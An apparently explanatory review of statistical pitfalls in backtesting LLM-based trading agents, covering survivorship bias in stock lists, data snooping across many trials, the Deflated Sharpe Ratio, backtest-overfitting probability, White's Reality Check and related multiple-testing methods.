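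The selection rule for *FinCon* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) looks more objective, but it uses information from the test period. As Xu and colleagues describe it, a stock needed more than 800 news articles over the training and test periods combined, which nobody could have counted when the test began. Companies that fail or quietly leave the market also tend to get less coverage, so a minimum number of articles can exclude them unintentionally. Xu and colleagues note that the effect on FinCon's returns is unknown. Measuring it would require reselecting the stocks using only articles from before the test and rerunning the agent.

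In *A Reflective LLM-based Agent to Guide Zero-shot Cryptocurrency Trading*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) test CryptoTrade, an agent that trades cryptocurrencies using prices, blockchain records and news. They chose bitcoin, ether and Solana for their prominence and their market values on 2 June 2024, but the main tests use data from 2023. Solana rose by 177% in one test window, from 1 October to 1 December 2023, so the June 2024 market value used to select it reflected that gain.

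Xu and colleagues are careful here because the date of the market values does not prove when the coins were chosen. Bitcoin and ether were also the two largest cryptocurrencies at the start of 2023, so they would have been obvious choices at the time. The case for Solana is less clear. Li, Luo and colleagues also tested each coin in a falling market, where Solana lost 36%, and compared the agent with buying and holding the same coin. The falling-market test and the comparison make the choice of coins less of a problem for judging the agent, but they don't make a return on Solana typical of cryptocurrencies in general.

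We can see the effect of hindsight without any agent by using the stock list in Wang's rta-bench-1, which contains 56 of today's large companies. The table shows the return from holding all 56 in equal amounts.

| Period | 56 companies | SPY | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +40.1% | +17.2% | +22.9 points |
| 2022 | −12.4% | −18.6% | +6.2 points |
| January to November 2026 | +11.4% | +12.1% | −0.7 points |

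Three periods are too few to establish that the advantage is larger for periods further from the date of the list. A better benchmark for 2020 would be an equal-weighted portfolio of the companies that were large in January 2020, because it would remove the difference in weighting.

The agents' apparent performance depends on the market baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model to beat SPY in 2020, trailed the 56 companies it was choosing from by almost 15 points. Wang's test of individual trades is less exposed to this problem because it compares each stock with others from the same list. Since the list favoured the agents, their failure to show any significant alpha is, if anything, more convincing.

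### How to repair the list

The most thorough remedy is to use point-in-time data. Before the backtest starts, the researcher chooses a rule for which stocks are eligible, such as membership of the S&P 500. Whenever the agent may choose new stocks, the program offers it only the stocks that met the rule on that date, including those of companies that later failed. Li and colleagues do this at the start of every window in FINSABER. Where no historical list exists, a researcher can sometimes rebuild one from old trading records, as Ranse did, but should then check how much mistakes in the list could change the results.

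The backtest also needs a rule for when a stock in the portfolio stops trading. If another company buys the business for cash, the program should credit the cash. If shareholders receive shares in the buyer, the program should convert the holding on the terms of the merger. If the company goes bankrupt, the program should use the price at which an investor could still have sold, or a documented estimate of the return, such as Shumway and Warther's −55% where it applies. The researcher can then rerun the backtest with a total loss instead to see how much the estimate matters. A stock that only leaves an index still has a market price, so the agent can sell it normally.

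A simpler option is to fix a small set of stocks and limit the claim to that set. Testing an agent on five companies can provide evidence about its performance on those five, provided the researcher selected them using only information from before the test window and keeps any that fail. Xu and colleagues stress that the set must predate the period being replayed. Choosing five stocks in 2026 for a backtest of 2020 does not meet this condition.

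None of these steps removes what the language model learned in training. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* cites evidence that language models tend to favour large companies when given conflicting information, and suggests that training text dominated by successful companies may be a cause. An agent with a perfect list of companies from 2010 might still favour those that appear most often in its training text. This is look-ahead bias, which requires separate remedies.

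These repairs are rare. Xu and colleagues assessed the choice of assets in 14 papers on LLM trading and found no backtest that reconstructed past membership or accounted for exits, although 11 of the papers explained their choice or mentioned a related limitation. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* reviewed 164 papers and found that only two (1.2%) discussed survivorship bias, while 26.8% discussed look-ahead bias.

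### Why correcting for many trials doesn't help

A multiple-testing correction estimates how good the best of many trials would look by luck, but survivorship bias does not depend on the number of trials. The researcher in the first example ran only one backtest, so there were no multiple trials to correct for, and the result was still 7 points too high. If the researcher had tried 200 strategies on the same 90 stocks, a correction could have allowed for the luck of the best one, but not for the missing failed companies, whose absence would have inflated the returns of all 200.

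A longer backtest can make the problem worse. Suppose that hindsight adds 5 percentage points a year to a stock list's return over an index, and that this excess return has a standard deviation of 10 points a year. An agent that just holds the list would have a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 measured against the index. By the rule of thumb for t-statistics, its expected t-statistic would be 2 after 16 years and 3 after 36. A stricter threshold would only increase the number of years before the false discovery.

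The bootstrap can't remove this bias either, because it resamples the returns of the same surviving companies. A holdout has the same weakness if the researcher sets aside the last few years but chooses the companies from a list made after those years ended.

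## Why does the best of many strategies look good when none of them works?

Data snooping requires at least two results to choose between, whereas survivorship bias can spoil a single backtest. Suppose a researcher backtests 12 versions of a trading agent on the same year, none of which has any skill, and reports only the highest Sharpe ratio. A yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of data has a standard error of about 1, so the 12 results scatter around zero in roughly a bell curve.

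Each version has about a 16% chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 1. If the results are independent, the chance that all 12 fall short is 0.841¹², or about 13%, so the researcher has an 87% chance of finding at least one version with a ratio above 1. The chance of finding one above 2 is 24% with 12 versions and 90% with 100.

Recording returns every hour instead of every day would not help, because the standard error for a strategy with no skill depends on how many years the data cover and hardly at all on how often returns are recorded.

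Centring the results on zero is a simplification, because agents that hold stocks in a rising year will mostly have positive Sharpe ratios, with or without skill. For such agents, the following calculations make more sense when applied to the return above the market baseline.

### The expected best result

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for the average height of the best result. For *N* independent trials with no skill and one year of data,

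expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N* × e))

Here γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. Z⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below with probability *p*.

With 12 trials, Z⁻¹(1 − 1/12) is 1.38. Each trial has a one in 12 chance of exceeding this level, so on average one of the 12 does. The best trial is sometimes far above 1.38 but seldom far below it, so its average is higher than 1.38. The second term accounts for this with a higher level, 1.87, which each trial has only a one in 33 chance of exceeding. The weighted average of the two levels is 0.42 × 1.38 + 0.58 × 1.87, or about 1.7.

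The formula is an approximation for large *N*, but it is already close at *N* = 12, where the exact value is 1.63. For 100 trials, the blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) compares the formula's value of 2.53 with a simulated average of 2.50.

For any length of data, the expected best is the one-year figure divided by the square root of the number of years. The last column of this table gives the length of data at which the expected best falls to 1.

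| Independent trials | Expected best, 6 months | Expected best, 1 year | Expected best, 5 years | Years until it falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 45 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 10.6 |

Most of the inflation in the best result comes from the first few dozen trials. Going from 100 trials to 1,000 inflates it less than going from one to seven. A reader can therefore usefully correct for this with only a rough count of the trials, but not without knowing whether the researcher ran one or 100.

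Many LLM trading agents have been tested over only six months, and the shorter the test, the higher the Sharpe ratio we would expect from the best of several strategies with no skill. FinMem's reported Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla is about what we would expect from the best of only 20 independent trials with no skill, though this doesn't show that its developers ran 20 trials.

### The minimum backtest length

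Economists studied this problem long before the formula appeared. Lo and MacKinlay (1990), in *Data-Snooping Biases in Tests of Financial Asset Pricing Models*, examined tests that sort stocks into portfolios by a characteristic, such as company size, chosen because earlier data had suggested that it mattered. They used calculations and simulations to show that the resulting bias can be substantial. Even a researcher who runs only one such test can get a biased result, because other people found the characteristic by searching much the same data.

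Bailey and colleagues turned the expected maximum into a rule for planning a backtest:

minimum length in years = (expected best on one year of data ÷ target Sharpe ratio)²

For a target of 1, this gives the last column of the table. A researcher with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent configurations, and one with two years should try no more than about seven. The number of configurations grows quickly with the number of settings. Seven on/off settings make 128 configurations, for which the expected best on one year of data is 2.6.

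At the minimum length, the best of the worthless strategies still reaches the target on average, so only just reaching it is very weak evidence that a strategy works. Bailey and colleagues describe the minimum as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding false discoveries.

They also simulated performance after selection. They generated random price paths with no trend, split each in half, and picked the path with the highest Sharpe ratio in the first half. The selected paths' ratios averaged about 1.7 in the first half and about zero in the second.

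In two further simulations, the winners lost money in the second half, and Bailey and colleagues conclude that a good backtest can predict losses. One simulation forced every path to have the same average return over the two halves combined, so a bad second half had to follow a good first half. The other used paths that tend to drift back towards a fixed level. Some trading profits may behave like that, but we can't tell from the simulations how many do. It is safer to conclude that there is no reason to expect a profit from a strategy selected by luck.

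### What counts as a trial

All these calculations depend on *N*, and with LLM agents it isn't obvious what to count. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a researcher tries four prompts with three memory settings, making 12 configurations, and runs each five times, making 60 simulated trading records.

A researcher who averages the five runs of each configuration and reports the best average is choosing from 12 results, while one who reports the best single run is choosing from 60. Both require the same computation, but the number of trials differs because it depends on which results the researcher could have picked.

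The same principle applies to stocks and time periods. If a researcher tests an agent on ten stocks and reports only the best three, that selection adds trials, because the researcher could have picked any three. Reporting the average of all ten adds none.

Xu and colleagues recommend keeping a log that includes failed candidates, changes made after looking at returns, and decisions about when to stop. Stopping decisions matter because a researcher might keep writing prompts until one has a Sharpe ratio above 1.5. On one year of data, a prompt with no skill has about a 7% chance of reaching that level, so if the results were independent, finding one that did would take about 15 attempts on average. A lucky researcher might succeed on the third attempt and report three trials, even though they would have kept going until a prompt passed.

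### Why repeated runs don't correct for selection

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers often run an agent several times and average the results. This measures how much the agent's performance varies between runs, but every run replays the same market history. If a prompt happens to favour energy stocks and the test year was good for energy, the agent will tend to do well in every run.

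Averaging repeated runs helps little. Suppose none of the 12 configurations has any skill, and their luck with the test year has a standard deviation of 1 in Sharpe ratio. Randomness in the model's replies adds a further standard deviation of 0.5 to each run. If the researcher runs each configuration once, the expected best Sharpe ratio is 1.86. Averaging five runs of each reduces it to 1.71, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it only to 1.66.

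FinMem is a real case, because its developers picked its risk setting by test-period return. Xu and colleagues note that the developers also reported five repeated runs and a Wilcoxon test, which checks whether one set of paired results tends to be higher than another. Neither corrects for the choice of setting. If the chosen setting suited Tesla's price movements over the six-month test period by luck, it would have suited them in the repeated runs too.

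The choice of risk setting probably doesn't explain FinMem's whole result. With three independent settings and no skill, the expected best Sharpe ratio over six months would be about 1.2, well below FinMem's 2.68. Any other choices the developers made using the same test period would add to the bias.

### Correlated trials

The formula treats trials as independent, but 12 versions of the same agent usually make many of the same trades. Their results rise and fall together, so the best of them stands out less than the best of 12 unrelated strategies would.

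If every pair of trials has the same correlation ρ, the expected best result is the value for independent trials multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 100 trials and a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 2.5 to 1.8, the same as for about 16 independent trials. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 0.8, the same as for about three. The number of independent trials that would give the same expected best is called the effective number of trials.

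Real correlations vary from pair to pair, so researchers have to estimate the effective number. Bailey and colleagues suggest principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that account for most of the variation in the trials' returns. Researchers can also group similar trials into clusters and count the clusters. Both methods involve judgement, for example about how similar two trials must be to share a cluster. A cautious researcher can report results for both the full count and the effective number.

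Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched for the most profitable monthly trading rule. They tried 8,800 combinations, varying the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 over about four years, although the prices contained no monthly pattern.

We would expect the best of 8,800 independent rules to reach about 1.9 over four years. A result of 1.27 is closer to what 100 independent rules would give, which makes sense because buying on the 11th day of each month is nearly the same as buying on the 12th. One simulated price history isn't enough to determine the effective number of independent rules, but it was clearly large enough to mislead, since the chance of such a result from a worthless rule was below 1% by an ordinary test that ignored the search.

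### The Deflated Sharpe Ratio

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) estimates the probability that a chosen strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds the highest ratio we would expect to see if none of the strategies tried had any skill. The estimate also corrects for returns that don't follow a bell curve.

The calculation has two steps, which Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, sets out in full. The first finds the threshold, SR₀:

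SR₀ = √*V* × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N* × e))]

The part in square brackets is the formula from earlier. *V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, so the threshold rises if the trials' results are widely spread. The second step compares the chosen strategy's Sharpe ratio, SR, with the threshold:

Deflated Sharpe Ratio = Z[(SR − SR₀) × √(*T* − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + ¼ × (kurtosis − 1) × SR²)]

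*T* is the number of returns, and Z converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the returns are daily, SR and SR₀ must be daily ratios, which are yearly ratios divided by √252.

Skewness measures whether large returns tend to be gains or losses. It is negative for a strategy that makes many small gains and occasionally suffers a large loss. Kurtosis measures how often extreme returns occur, and is 3 for a bell curve. When the measured Sharpe ratio is positive, negative skewness and high kurtosis both increase the denominator and bring the result closer to one half. A strategy that usually makes small gains can look excellent until its first large loss, so its record is less reliable than the Sharpe ratio suggests.

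The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* considers a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days (about five years), the best of 100 trials whose yearly ratios had a variance of 0.5. The threshold is therefore √0.5 × 2.53, or 1.79. With a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, the Deflated Sharpe Ratio is 0.90, which is below the usual requirement of 0.95. If the returns had followed a bell curve, it would have been 0.94. If the strategy had been the only one tested, it would have been above 0.9999, even with the skewed returns.

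The 0.90 means that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.79 would produce a measured ratio below 2.5 about 90% of the time. The blog post wrongly interprets it as a 90% chance that the true ratio is positive, but the comparison is with 1.79, not zero. Like a p-value, the 0.90 doesn't take into account how rare good strategies are.

A requirement of 0.95 is also stricter than it sounds. If someone tests 100 independent strategies with no skill on one year of data, the winner would need a Sharpe ratio of about 4.2 to pass, which would happen in only one or two such searches in a thousand. A test that let through 5% of these searches would require about 3.3. The strictness makes false discoveries rare, but an excellent strategy with a true ratio of 2 would reach 4.2 only about 1% of the time. Failing to reach 0.95 is therefore weak evidence that a strategy has no skill, especially when the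 data cover a short period.

With a single trial there is no selection, so the expected best result for a worthless strategy is its average, zero. The formula breaks down at *N* = 1, because Z⁻¹(0) is minus infinity, so the researcher sets the threshold to the baseline instead. The rest of the calculation adjusts for the length of the record and the shape of the returns. Gencay points out that this favors researchers who specify one hypothesis in advance. They should get this advantage only if the hypothesis did come first. Someone who chose it after reading about what worked in the same years is in the position Lo and MacKinlay described.

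When trials are correlated, *V* and *N* have to describe the same set of results. Correlated trials have similar Sharpe ratios, so *V* is already small. If a researcher keeps this *V* and also reduces *N* from 100 to an effective number of three, they correct for the correlation twice and set the threshold too low. If *N* is the number of clusters, *V* should be the variance between clusters.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

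The Deflated Sharpe Ratio is used to assess the winning strategy. Researchers can also test the method of choosing it, by checking whether the configuration that does best in one period also tends to do well in others. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, define that probability as the chance that the best configuration on one part of the data ranks below the median of all the candidates on the rest.

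A researcher could estimate the winning strategy's true performance with a holdout, but a single holdout in finance is often too short to be conclusive, and a different one might give a different answer. If the researcher tests only the winner, and only once, the result is a fair estimate however many candidates lost. Bailey and colleagues also object that a holdout ignores the number of trials, but this objection is too strong when the holdout is used this way.

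Their alternative, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, uses each part of the data both for choosing and for testing:

1. Put the returns of all *N* trials in a table, with one row per day and one column per trial.
2. Cut the table into an even number of equal blocks of consecutive days.
3. Choose half of the blocks and find the trial with the highest Sharpe ratio on them.
4. Rank all the trials on the other half, with 1 as the worst, and note the winner's rank.
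5. Repeat for every possible way of choosing half of the blocks.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the winner ranks below the median. Four blocks can be split in six ways, and 16 blocks in 12,870 ways. Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks for most purposes, so with four years of data each block is about three months long.

Suppose configuration 7 ranks first of 12 on blocks A and B but ninth on C and D. That split counts towards overfitting. If configuration 2 ranks first on C and D but tenth on A and B, that split counts towards overfitting too.

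If none of the trials has any skill and their returns are independent over time, the winner on one half is equally likely to rank high or low on the other, so the probability of overfitting is about 50%. Bailey and colleagues calculated 55% for the monthly trading rules on random prices. They then added a real monthly pattern by raising returns slightly on the first five trading days of each month. The best rule's Sharpe ratio rose only from 1.27 to 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%, so cross-validation separated the two cases much more clearly than the Sharpe ratios did.

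They also checked the method on artificial data with 100 trials, one with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and the rest with zero. Over 1,000 days, the estimated probability was between 70% and 80%, because one of the zero-Sharpe trials often looked best by chance. Over 2,000 days, it fell to between 40% and 50%. Across a wide range of such cases, the estimates differed from the theoretical values by 2.1 percentage points on average.

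The amount of data seriously limits this comparison for LLM trading agents. A one-year backtest leaves about six months for each half, so each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. This makes the ranks very noisy, and the result may be close to 50% even if some configurations are moderately better than others. With only 12 configurations, the ranks are also coarse.

The probability can be high even when all the candidates are good. If 12 good configurations perform equally well, the winner on one half of the data will often rank below the median on the other. The probability can also be low when the winner loses money, because a strategy can consistently beat a set of terrible ones. In an LLM agent's search, Gencay found a winner that kept its rank on later data but lost most of its measured performance. It is therefore useful to report both measures, along with the result on a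 holdout.

The result also depends on which strategies the table includes. Leaving out failed trials makes the winner's rank misleading, and so does adding strategies that anything would beat. If an optimisation program improves a strategy step by step, Bailey and colleagues would include only the final version. They also warn against using the probability of overfitting to choose a strategy, because the search would then overfit to that probability.

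To calculate the Deflated Sharpe Ratio, a researcher needs the number of trials, the variance of their Sharpe ratios, and the length, skewness and kurtosis of the winner's returns. The cross-validation requires every trial's returns on the same dates. Xu and colleagues assessed how 16 papers on LLM trading handled selection and repeated runs, and found that none of the evaluations used either measure or any other multiple-testing correction. Readers can't calculate either measure from the average results that such papers usually publish.

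## How does White's Reality Check test the best of many strategies?

Researchers who use the Deflated Sharpe Ratio on correlated trials have to estimate how many independent trials those trials are equivalent to. The Reality Check avoids this estimate. It uses the daily returns of every strategy tried to calculate how good the best one would look if none were better than the market baseline.

The null hypothesis is that no candidate has a higher expected performance than the baseline. If f_k is the amount by which strategy *k* outperforms the baseline on a given day, and E(f_k) is its long-run average, the hypothesis is

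max E(f_k) ≤ 0, taken over all strategies *k*

The test asks whether the best strategy beat the baseline by more than luck would explain, given how many others could have won instead.

### From daily returns to a p-value

The procedure in White has five steps:

1. For each strategy and each day, calculate the performance difference. For trading strategies, this is log(1 + strategy's return) − log(1 + baseline's return).
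2. Average each strategy's differences over the *n* days of the backtest and multiply by √*n*. The largest result is the test statistic, *V*.
3. Build a new history of *n* days by drawing blocks of days from the old one.
4. Average each strategy's differences over the new history, subtract its average from the original backtest, and multiply by √*n*. Record the largest result, *V*\*.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which *V*\* exceeds *V*.

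Step 3 uses the stationary bootstrap, devised by Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano. The computer starts from a random day in the original history. For each later day, it usually takes the next day in the history, but with a fixed probability *q* it jumps to a new random day. If it reaches the end of the history, it continues from the beginning. With *q* = 0.1, the blocks of consecutive days are ten days long on average. The random block lengths make the new series stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour is the same at every point.

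The subtraction in step 4 is called recentring. Suppose a strategy beat the baseline by 0.09% a day. Its averages in the new histories will scatter around 0.09%, and about half of them will be higher, whether or not the strategy is good. Subtracting 0.09% moves the centre of the scatter to zero, where it would be if the strategy were exactly as good as the baseline. White recentres every strategy at zero, which is the cautious choice. The null hypothesis also allows strategies to be worse than the baseline, but the best result due to luck tends to be largest when they all equal it.

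### An example with four strategies

Suppose a researcher backtests four versions of an agent over 400 days. For each version, the daily difference from the baseline has a standard deviation of 1%, and the correlation between any two versions is 0.5. Since √400 is 20, the results might be as follows:

| Version | Average daily difference | Multiplied by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09% | 1.8 |
| B | 0.05% | 1.0 |
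| C | 0.02% | 0.4 |
| D | −0.03% | −0.6 |

The test statistic is 1.8. The computer then creates 1,000 new histories. Here are the recentred results for four of them, chosen to show different outcomes:

| New history | A | B | C | D | Largest | Above 1.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.9 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | No |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | No |
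| 4 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 | Yes |

In history 1, version A beat the baseline by 0.06% a day, so its recentred result is (0.06 − 0.09) × 20, or −0.6.

We would expect A's own result to exceed 1.8 in about 36 of the 1,000 histories. A researcher who looked only at A would report a p-value of 0.036, called the naive p-value, which passes the usual 5% test. But the largest of the four results exceeds 1.8 in about 108 histories, so the Reality Check p-value is 0.108, which doesn't pass. In the other 72 histories, as in history 2, another version exceeds 1.8 by chance while A does not. If that had happened in the real backtest, the researcher would have reported the other version.

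### Why whole days stay together

When the computer draws a day, it takes every strategy's return from that day. If versions A and B both hold chip stocks, a day on which chip stocks rose helps both in the new history, as it did in the old one. The new histories therefore preserve the correlations between strategies without anyone having to estimate them. Drawing separate days for each strategy would destroy the correlations and treat the trials as independent.

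In the example, the corrected p-value would be 0.136 if the four versions were independent and 0.065 if their correlation were 0.9. If they were identical, no correction would be needed. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the naive p-value by the number of trials, gives 0.144 in every case. Romano and Wolf (2005) explain in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* that such corrections are safe because they allow for the worst possible dependence between trials, but that this makes them more likely to miss strategies that work.

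The difference matters much more with thousands of trials. White tried to forecast the daily return of the S&P 500 from June 1991 to May 1994 with 3,654 models, each using a different set of three indicators from a list of 29. The model that best predicted the market's direction was right on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for a forecast based only on the average past return. Its naive p-value was 0.0036, and its Reality Check p-value was 0.204.

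If the 3,654 models had been independent, correcting the naive p-value of 0.0036 would have raised it to almost 1. The corrected p-value was instead 0.204, about what 60 independent models would give. The estimate of 60 is imprecise because the naive p-value depends on only about two of White's 500 new histories. Still, the models clearly overlapped a lot, and White found that the corrected p-value barely changed over long stretches as he added more models.

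### A century of trading rules

The main application is *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, a 1999 study by Sullivan, Timmermann and White. In 1992, William Brock, Josef Lakonishok and Blake LeBaron had tested 26 rules for trading on past prices, using the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 1986. All 26 beat holding cash. But investors had been experimenting with such rules for a century, and the well-known ones may have become well known because they happened to fit that history.

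Sullivan and colleagues therefore built a much larger set of rules that investors could have considered. They took five types of rule from academic papers and trading manuals and varied the settings, which gave 7,846 rules, including the original 26. A typical rule is to buy when the price rises above its five-day average and bet on a fall when it drops below. They also added ten years of Dow data and tested the rules on S&P 500 futures (contracts on the future level of the index), which are cheap to trade. They compared returns with those from staying out of the market.

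| Data | Best rule's yearly return | Naive p-value | Reality Check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow, 1897–1986 | 18.65% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow, 1987–1996 | 14.41% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 9.43% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

The result for 1897–1986 easily survives the correction, so a search among these rules doesn't explain it. But the Reality Check corrects only for the search. The backtest used the same closing prices for the signal and the trade, and some of those prices may have been out of date. When Sullivan and colleagues delayed every trade by a day, the highest return over the full century fell from 17.2% to 7.8%. That return was still significant, but the highest Sharpe ratio no longer was (corrected p-value 0.26). The returns also exclude trading costs. The best rule without the delay traded 63 times a year and would have broken even at a cost of 0.27%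 per trade. Sullivan and colleagues think investors probably paid more than that in the early decades.

The five-day average, the best rule through 1986, earned only 2.8% a year after that. Its p-value of 0.322 needs no correction, because Sullivan and colleagues chose the rule using earlier data. The p-value implies a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so ten years of data can't rule out a modest profit, but they make a continued return of 18.65% very unlikely. Leaving out 1987, the year of the October crash, doesn't change the conclusion. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that lower trading costs and easier trading may have removed the patterns the rules had exploited.

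A different rule did best in 1987–1996, with a naive p-value of 0.004. It made only six trades in those ten years and held stocks for about 97% of the time the trades covered, while the Dow more than tripled. The rule beat cash mainly by holding stocks, so a comparison with buying and holding the index would have been more informative. The corrected p-value of 0.341 doesn't show that the rule's expected return was zero. Stocks probably do have a higher expected return than cash, but detecting it with 7,846 candidates takes much stronger evidence.

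On the futures data, Sullivan and colleagues recalculated the p-value as each rule entered the test. It was about 0.3 after the first few rules and rose to about 0.6 as the next few hundred did not beat the best so far. A better rule then brought it below 0.4, but by the end it had climbed to about 0.9. The order of the rules was arbitrary, so only the final p-value counts. A researcher who stopped early would have got a much lower one.

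The results hardly depend on block length. In an earlier version of the paper, Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998) report a corrected p-value for the futures of 0.926 with an average block length of 100 days, 0.908 with ten days and 0.909 with two days.

### How poor strategies weaken the test

Peter Hansen's *A Test for Superior Predictive Ability* (2005) showed that adding poor strategies can make the Reality Check miss a good one. Suppose the researcher in the four-strategy example adds version E, which loses to the baseline by 0.5% a day and has a standard deviation of 3%. Recentring shifts E's average result to zero, as if it matched the baseline, and its results are so volatile that they exceed 1.8 in about 27% of the new histories. If E is independent of the others, adding it raises the Reality Check p-value from 0.108 to about 0.35, although the evidence for A hasn't changed.

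Hansen made two changes. His test divides each strategy's average by its standard error, so volatile strategies are no longer more likely to produce the largest result. In the example, this lowers the p-value to about 0.14. The test also no longer treats clearly bad strategies as equal to the baseline. If a strategy's t-statistic is below −√(2 ln ln *n*), which is −1.9 for 400 days, its results in the new histories stay centred on its own poor average. E has a t-statistic of −3.3, so it almost never produces the largest result, and the p-value returns to about 0.11. Version D, with a t-statistic of −0.6, could easily be as good as the baseline, so the test still recentres it at zero.

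Hansen's changes matter for LLM trading agents because a search over prompts is likely to include some that trade constantly and lose money to fees. Under the original Reality Check, a researcher who includes these failures may get a higher p-value than one who tried the same number of mediocre prompts. A low p-value from the original test is still good evidence, since including poor strategies can only make a low p-value harder to get.

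### Finding every strategy that beats the baseline

The Reality Check tests whether the best strategy beats the baseline, but an investor may also want to know which of the others do. Testing each one separately at the 5% level would again make it too easy for some to pass by luck. Romano and Wolf's stepwise method identifies as many strategies that beat the baseline as it can while keeping the chance of wrongly including even one at about 5%.

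Suppose four versions of an agent, again with correlations of 0.5, have t-statistics of 2.5, 2.1, 1.0 and −0.6. If none of the four were better than the baseline, the largest t-statistic would exceed 2.16 only 5% of the time. The version at 2.5 passes this threshold, and the method sets it aside. The largest of three results tends to be smaller than the largest of four, so the threshold for the remaining three versions drops to 2.06, and the version at 2.1 passes. Neither of the last two reaches the next threshold, 1.92, so the method stops with two versions identified as better than the baseline. Applying the first threshold to all four would have identified only one.

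Romano and Wolf tested the stepwise method on simulated data with 40 strategies, 20 of which were better than the baseline, and allowed a 10% chance of wrongly identifying any strategy as better. In one set of simulations with uncorrelated strategies, a single step found 9.0 of the 20 on average, and the stepwise method found 13.7. In another set, where the good strategies all had the same small advantage, the stepwise method increased the average only from 3.7 to 4.1.

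Romano and Wolf, like Hansen, recommend dividing by the standard error, though this doesn't always find more of the good strategies. It raised the number found from 4.1 to 7.8 in one set of simulations but reduced it from 13.7 to 10.6 in another, because the strategies with the highest returns there were also the most volatile.

Researchers don't have to program these tests themselves. The Python package arch has a module based on the papers by White, Hansen, and Romano and Wolf, according to its *References*.

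### The trials that nobody recorded

All three tests need the return series of every candidate over the same days. In the four-strategy example, leaving out C and D would lower the Reality Check p-value from 0.108 to 0.064, and leaving out B as well would lower it to the naive 0.036. The calculation would be correct each time, and a reader could not tell from the result that trials were missing.

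White suggests a way for several researchers to account for each other's trials without revealing their strategies or daily returns. They agree on the data, the baseline and the settings of the random number generator, so they all draw the same new histories. The first researcher passes on the best result so far and the largest recentred result in each new history (501 numbers for 500 histories). The next researcher tests another strategy on the same histories and replaces any number the new strategy exceeds with the new strategy's own. The final p-value covers everyone's trials.

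The scheme works only if researchers agree to it before they start, and it can't recover discarded trials. Sullivan and colleagues therefore reconstructed a set of rules that investors might have tried. They acknowledge that the real search may have been larger, in which case their corrected p-values would be too low. They argue that missing rules would matter only if they behaved very differently from the included ones and were not much better than the best of them. A near copy of an included rule would hardly affect the p-value, and a much better rule would have become the new winner.

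This argument is fairly convincing for rules based on past prices, because they come in a few families with a few settings each. A search over prompts for a language model has no such list of settings. A researcher who saved the discarded prompts and can still run the same model can rerun them and include the results. Otherwise, the researcher would have to guess what the missing prompts were and how differently those agents would have traded. Other people's unpublished attempts on the same stocks and years are even harder to reconstruct.

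The choice of candidates can change the p-value considerably, even on the same data. For the Dow in 1987–1996, the best of the original 26 rules had a naive p-value of 0.055, which Sullivan and colleagues corrected to 0.154 when they counted only those 26. The best of all 7,846 rules had a naive p-value of 0.004 and a corrected p-value of 0.341.

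## How do Harvey and Liu correct a reported Sharpe ratio, and do such corrections hold up?

Readers of a published backtest rarely have the daily returns of every strategy tried, so they can't run White's Reality Check. In *Backtesting*, Harvey and Liu give a rougher correction that needs only the reported Sharpe ratio, the length of the backtest and the number of trials. Investment firms already had a simpler habit of cutting any backtested Sharpe ratio by 50%. When Harvey and Liu presented their work to groups of practitioners, nobody disputed that this was the standard discount. Harvey and Liu call the flat 50% cut a serious mistake because the right discount depends heavily on how strong the original result was.

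### From a Sharpe ratio to a haircut

The correction has three steps:

1. Multiply the yearly Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years to get a t-statistic, and find its p-value.
2. Raise the p-value to allow for the number of trials.
3. Find the t-statistic that would have this higher p-value in a single test, and divide it by the square root of the number of years.

The result is the haircut Sharpe ratio, and the percentage reduction is the haircut.

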